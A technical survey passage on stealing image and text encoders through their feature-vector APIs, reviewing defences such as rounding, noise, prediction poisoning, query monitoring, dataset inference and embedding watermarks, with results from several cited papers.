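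For text, computing cost more than the vectors. Tamber and colleagues estimate that vectors for their full dataset cost $68 from Cohere and $88 from OpenAI, and that training the larger copy took 268 hours of rented GPU time, or about $198. Their copies trained on 100,000 texts needed about six hours. At the same rates, the Cohere copy that averaged 67.5 would have cost roughly $5, including the vectors. Some of the vectors were free because Cohere had published its own for the same collection of web passages.

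## Why defences built for class scores protect feature vectors poorly

Most customers of a classifier need less detail than its scores contain, so the provider can alter the scores without changing which label comes first. If the cat photograph gets 0.83 for cat and 0.12 for dog, the provider can change every score by up to 0.35 and "cat" still comes first. It can also withhold the scores and return only the label. Customers who just want the label lose nothing, and in most experiments the attacker gets a worse copy.

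An encoder's output has no top label for a defence to preserve. A customer's linear classifier for ten classes is unaffected by changes in at least 503 of a vector's 512 directions, so a provider who knew the classifier's weights could add a large perturbation in those directions without changing the customer's predictions. But the provider doesn't know the weights, and the next customer's classifier will depend on different directions.

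### Rounding and dropping features

Rounding scores is a weak defence even for classifiers. When Orekondy and colleagues rounded every score to two decimals, their copy lost only about 1% of its accuracy. But rounding affects customers little, since it rarely changes the top label.

Liu and colleagues adapted three classifier defences, including rounding, to encoders. In their tests, the customer trained and tested a downstream classifier on the altered vectors, and the attacker trained a surrogate on them. The table gives percentage accuracy on traffic signs for the encoder trained on STL10.

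| Change to each vector | Target accuracy | Stolen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.97 | 74.57 |
| Round to two decimals | 74.62 | 75.69 |
| Round to one decimal | 66.25 | 75.10 |
| Keep the 100 largest features | 72.85 | 74.87 |
| Keep the 10 largest features | 48.67 | 63.44 |
| Keep the largest feature | 18.59 | 17.58 |
| Crafted perturbation, length up to 5 | 67.51 | 71.19 |
| Crafted perturbation, up to 0.1 per feature | 49.60 | 42.65 |

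Rounding feature vectors to one decimal place lowered customers' accuracy by almost nine percentage points but did not lower the attacker's. This is probably because rounding errors vary from picture to picture, so they largely average out as the surrogate trains. The finished surrogate then returns unrounded vectors, while the customer's classifier must label each new picture from a single rounded vector.

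Returning only an encoder's largest features is like returning only a classifier's highest scores. With ten features left, the copy was almost 15 points more accurate than the service it copied. Averaging may explain this too. A feature near the cut-off appears in some answers and is zero in others, so the copy learns a value in between, and its own vectors contain information about more than ten features. The copy was less accurate than the service when the encoder trained on Food101 kept only five features (28.2% against 36.4%), but few customers would pay for a service with such low accuracy.

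### Random noise, and why an offset matters

A classifier's provider can add noise to the scores and discard any draw that changes the top label. An encoder's provider has no such check. The noise also does less harm to a copy than one might expect. If the noise $\eta$ has mean $\mu$, the expected squared error of a surrogate that returns $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s-(t+\eta)\|^2 = \|s-t-\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\eta-\mu\|^2 .$$

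The last term doesn't depend on $s$, so the best surrogate returns $t+\mu$. When $\mu=0$, this is still an exact copy of the clean encoder, although training needs more data to get close to it.

The Cont-Steal paper tested zero-mean noise on a CIFAR10 encoder, using STL10 for both the queries and the downstream task. Raising the noise level from 0 to 10 made the target useless for this task, cutting its accuracy from 73.4% to 9.8%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The copy still partly worked, with its accuracy falling from 72.9% to 41.0%.

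Dziedzic and colleagues got a different result when they used noise with a mean of 10. They copied a CIFAR10 encoder using 9,000 queries and a mean squared error loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 in percent.

| Standard deviation of noise | Customer, mean 0 | Copy, mean 0 | Customer, mean 10 | Copy, mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
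| 2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 55.8 |

When the noise had a mean of zero, the customer and the copy did about equally well. With a mean of 10, the copy lost more than nine points at the lowest noise level and only one more point as the standard deviation rose to 4. So almost all the damage must have come from the constant offset of 10 on every feature rather than from the randomness.

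An offset is harmless to a customer, whose classifier only has to learn a different constant. But the surrogate has to learn to output values 10 higher on all 512 features, which may be slow. Dziedzic's team used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001, and Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. A single parameter would therefore need about 100,000 steps to move by 10. With 9,000 pictures in batches of 64, that is about 700 epochs, though it could take fewer if several layers each contribute part of the shift. A classifier trained on the copy's vectors may also learn more slowly because they all contain the same large offset.

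Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both concern how this attacker trained. A constant offset removes no information from the vectors, and Dziedzic and colleagues describe the result as applying to a non-adaptive attacker.

### Perturbations designed to spoil the copy

Prediction poisoning, a defence for classifiers, alters the scores so that an attacker who trains on them updates the surrogate model in the wrong direction. The provider can require the top label to stay the same.

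Dziedzic and colleagues worked out what an encoder would need instead. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the surrogate's $K$ features with respect to its parameters. With mean squared error, the surrogate's training step on one picture is proportional to

$$-\frac{2}{K}\,J^{\top}(s-t).$$

The provider wants an altered vector $\tilde t$ that changes the direction of this step while leaving the training of the customer's classifier almost unchanged. To calculate $\tilde t$, the provider needs stand-ins for the attacker's surrogate and the customer's classifier, as well as the labels of the customer's task. A provider with many customers would have to guess all their tasks and find one vector that suits every task.

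Liu and colleagues tested a simpler version that ignores the customer's side. The provider trains its own surrogate, with output $s'$, and moves each returned vector away from it. For a single $\ell_2$ distance and a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{t-s'}{\|t-s'\|}.$$

The defence maximises the attacker's full loss, which also covers altered pictures. The provider had an unrealistic advantage because it could use exactly the attacker's training settings.

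They conclude that this defence harms the copy only by harming the target. That fits the STL10 encoder, but their CIFAR10 results are more favourable to the defender. With perturbations of length 3, the target's accuracy on traffic signs rose from 80.7% to 82.4%, while the copy's fell from 79.4% to 71.1%. SimCLR reached 71.4% on the same number of pictures without any queries, so on this encoder and task the perturbation removed the whole benefit of stealing without lowering the target's accuracy. At the same length, it did not do so for the STL10 encoder, where the target reached 73.6% and the copy 73.7%, or for the Food101 encoder, where they reached 74.1% and 72.8%.

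The damage to customers also depends on how a perturbation spreads across the features. Changing each of 512 features by 0.1 moves the vector by $0.1\sqrt{512}\approx 2.3$ and cut the STL10 target's accuracy by 25 points. A longer perturbation, of length 3 but with no limit per feature, reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points. A possible explanation is that the formula for $\delta$ makes the largest changes where the target and the provider's surrogate differ most, which may often be in large features. A change of 0.1 everywhere can obscure the small features, which the rounding results show contain much of the useful information.

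*BESA* reports that attackers can partly undo perturbations to feature vectors.

### Watching for suspicious queries

A provider can try to detect attackers among its customers instead of altering its answers. PRADA, a detection method for classifiers, examines how an account's queries are distributed. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, it doesn't generalise to attacks that use only natural images, and such images are enough to copy an encoder. Normal queries are also harder to identify for an encoder, because customers of a general-purpose encoder may send almost anything, whereas a traffic-sign classifier should mostly receive traffic signs.

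Another defence makes each user solve a computational puzzle before receiving an answer, and gives harder puzzles to users whose queries reveal an unusual amount of information. It estimates that amount from the classifier's probabilities. A feature vector contains no probabilities, so Dziedzic and colleagues see no good way to set the difficulty, though a small fixed puzzle could still slow down mass querying.

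Their replacement looks for pairs of queries that seem to be two altered versions of one picture, because some contrastive attacks need such pairs. The provider passes each vector through the extra network left over from contrastive training and compares the result with the account's history. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.55, the method wrongly flagged 7.0% of queries and missed 34.1% of real pairs. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 cut the misses to 9.4% but raised the false alarms to 31.4%. Even at the 7.0% false alarm rate, a customer who sent 291,000 different pictures, the number Liu's team would have needed for its four classifiers, would trigger about 20,000 false alarms. The rate might also rise as the history grows, because chance matches become more likely.

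When the provider replaced the flagged vectors with heavy noise, an InfoNCE attacker's accuracy fell from about 53% to between 41% and 46%, while the customer's fell by only one or two points. This defence helps only against attackers who send two versions of each picture from the same account, so it doesn't help against *StolenEncoder*, which sends each picture once.

The defence in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* measures how much of the encoder's output space an account's queries cover. It relies on the observation that a customer with one task covers much less of the space than an attacker trying to copy the whole encoder. An honest customer with many unrelated tasks could be mistaken for an attacker, and *BESA* notes that anomalous queries remain difficult to define.

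### Recognising a stolen encoder

Dataset inference is meant to prove theft after it has happened. Training examples tend to lie farther from a classifier's decision boundaries than new examples do, and a copy inherits some of this pattern. If the owner's private training data lies farther from a suspect classifier's boundaries than new data does, the owner has evidence of copying.

An encoder has no decision boundaries, so Dziedzic and colleagues instead compared its contrastive loss on private and public pictures. For a supervised ImageNet classifier, one test with 64 pictures gave a p-value of about 0.00001, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. For a self-supervised ImageNet encoder, the p-value was 0.99, which is almost no evidence of a difference. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that encoders overfit their training data less because they train on heavily altered pictures.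 The classifier results were inconsistent, though. Two tests with 256 pictures gave p-values of 0.99 and 0.81.

A later version of dataset inference for encoders scores how similar a suspect encoder is to the target. Cont-Steal reports scores of 0.41 for a stolen encoder and 0.11 for an independent one, where the target itself scores 1. Fine-tuning the stolen encoder for a downstream task lowered its score to 0.17.

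Owners can also plant evidence of theft in advance. To watermark a classifier, the owner typically trains it to assign a chosen class to any picture with a secret trigger pattern. An encoder doesn't output classes, and its owner can't predict which classes customers will use. A backdoor planted in the encoder can make downstream classifiers err on pictures with the trigger, but the backdoor transferred poorly to copies. On CIFAR10, it worked on 99.8% of trigger pictures for the target encoder, 13.0% for a Cont-Steal copy and 9.5% for a clean encoder.

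SSLGuard, by Cong and colleagues, replaces the chosen class with a secret vector of 256 numbers. The owner fine-tunes the encoder and trains a small decoder so that pictures with the trigger produce vectors that decode to something close to the secret one. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{256}\approx 0.06$, so a decoded vector is unlikely to pass the similarity threshold of 0.5 by chance. Stolen copies showed the watermark on 90% to 100% of trigger pictures, while clean encoders showed it on none.

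The owner made the watermark carry over to stolen copies by simulating a theft during fine-tuning and training the watermark to survive it. Without that step, the copies showed no watermark. Both the simulated and real attackers trained with cosine similarity on STL10 images, so these tests don't show whether the watermark survives an attack with a different loss or very different queries.

Dziedzic and colleagues used rotation as a watermark, training the encoder so that a small added network could predict from a vector whether the picture had been turned by less or more than 180 degrees. On copies made without rotated queries, this network was right about 55% to 64% of the time, depending on the loss and the number of CIFAR10 queries. On an independently trained encoder it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. With many pictures, a statistical test can detect a gap of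 a few points. But the added network depends on the target's arrangement of features, so it might fail on an independent encoder that recorded rotation but arranged its features differently. The test therefore can't distinguish a copied watermark from a copied arrangement.

### Watermarks for text-embedding services

Most recent watermarks protect services that sell vectors for text. According to *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), such a watermark should be hard to notice, leave the vectors useful, survive attempts to remove it, carry over to a copied model, and identify copies without flagging models that aren't copies.

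A common design moves some vectors slightly towards a secret vector $w$. If $t$ is the original vector, the service returns

$$\tilde t = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,t+\lambda w}{\|(1-\lambda)\,t+\lambda w\|},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. A surrogate that imitates the service learns the same shift. The owner later sends a suspect service some texts that should be marked and some that should not, and tests whether the marked group lies closer to $w$. Unlike noise, the watermark doesn't need to make the copy worse, so it can be small enough for customers to ignore.

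EmbMarker (2023) marks texts that contain certain secret words. WARDEN uses several sets of words and several secret vectors, and EspeW changes only some of the features. WET applies a secret linear transformation to every vector and has no trigger words. *RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking all texts whose vectors fall in secret regions of the output space. The paper compares four schemes on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. The table gives p-values, and a value below 0.05 counts as proof of copying.

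| Watermark | No removal attempt | Paraphrased texts | Shifted feature order | CSE removal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | below 0.0001 | above 0.25 | below 0.001 | below 0.02 |
| EspeW | below $10^{-10}$ | above 0.83 | below 0.003 | below $10^{-11}$ |
| WET | below $10^{-10}$ | below $10^{-10}$ | above 0.46 | below $10^{-10}$ |
| RegionMarker | below 0.0001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.003 | below 0.05 |

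Paraphrasing can remove the trigger words that WARDEN and EspeW depend on. WET fails when the features are reordered, because its test reverses the secret transformation and needs every feature in its original place. A new downstream classifier works equally well with the features in any order, so an attacker loses little by reordering them. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) addresses the same weakness with a fingerprint meant to survive rotating, rescaling or shifting the vectors.

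*From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemMark, which also uses secret regions but generates a different watermark for each text with a small network. They tested it on four datasets against three attacks: CSE, reducing the number of features, and a thief who tries to recognise the owner's test queries. SemMark's p-value stayed below one in a million in every test. When the thief didn't try to remove the watermark, the copy's accuracy was within half a point of a copy made without one, while CSE lowered accuracy by up to four points. EmbMarker, WARDEN and EspeW all failed against the thief who looked for test queries, because texts packed with trigger words are easy to spot.

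The two papers report different results for EspeW. After CSE on SST-2, Yang's team could still detect it with a p-value below $10^{-11}$, while Li's team got a p-value above 0.34. The copies were about equally accurate, at 86.7% and 86.8%, so the strength of the removal attempt doesn't obviously explain the difference.

Li and colleagues also measured how far each watermark moves the vectors. SemMark's watermarked vectors had an average cosine similarity of 94% to 97% with the originals, while WET's had only 27% to 29%. Copies trained on WET's vectors still reached 93.1% accuracy on SST-2, against 93.4% without a watermark, because a new classifier can adjust to WET's linear transformation. But document search would work much worse for a customer who had already stored unwatermarked vectors, because the new vectors would no longer match the old ones.

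Region-based watermarks may also flag innocent models as copies. Texts in one region naturally lie closer to some vectors than texts elsewhere do. When Li's team replaced SemMark's generated watermarks with one fixed vector, they detected a "watermark" on all four datasets in a model trained on unwatermarked vectors. RegionMarker gives each region its own fixed vector and uses the smallest p-value from any region. With eight regions and independent tests, an innocent model would have a $1-0.95^8\approx 34\%$ chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, even if no region's texts were naturally closer to its vector.

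*Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoMark, which is meant to fix this. GeoMark uses the vector of one real text as the secret vector for all marked texts, and marks only texts near chosen points that lie far from it. An innocent encoder that arranges texts similarly should therefore keep the marked texts away from the secret one. The owner also gets the secret text's vector from the suspect service, so reordering the features changes both vectors in the same way and doesn't affect their similarity. Chen and colleagues report that the watermark remained detectable after paraphrasing, changes to the features and CSE on four datasets. They too count any p-value below 0.05 as proof, but at that threshold an owner who tested 100 innocent services would expect to accuse about five of them.
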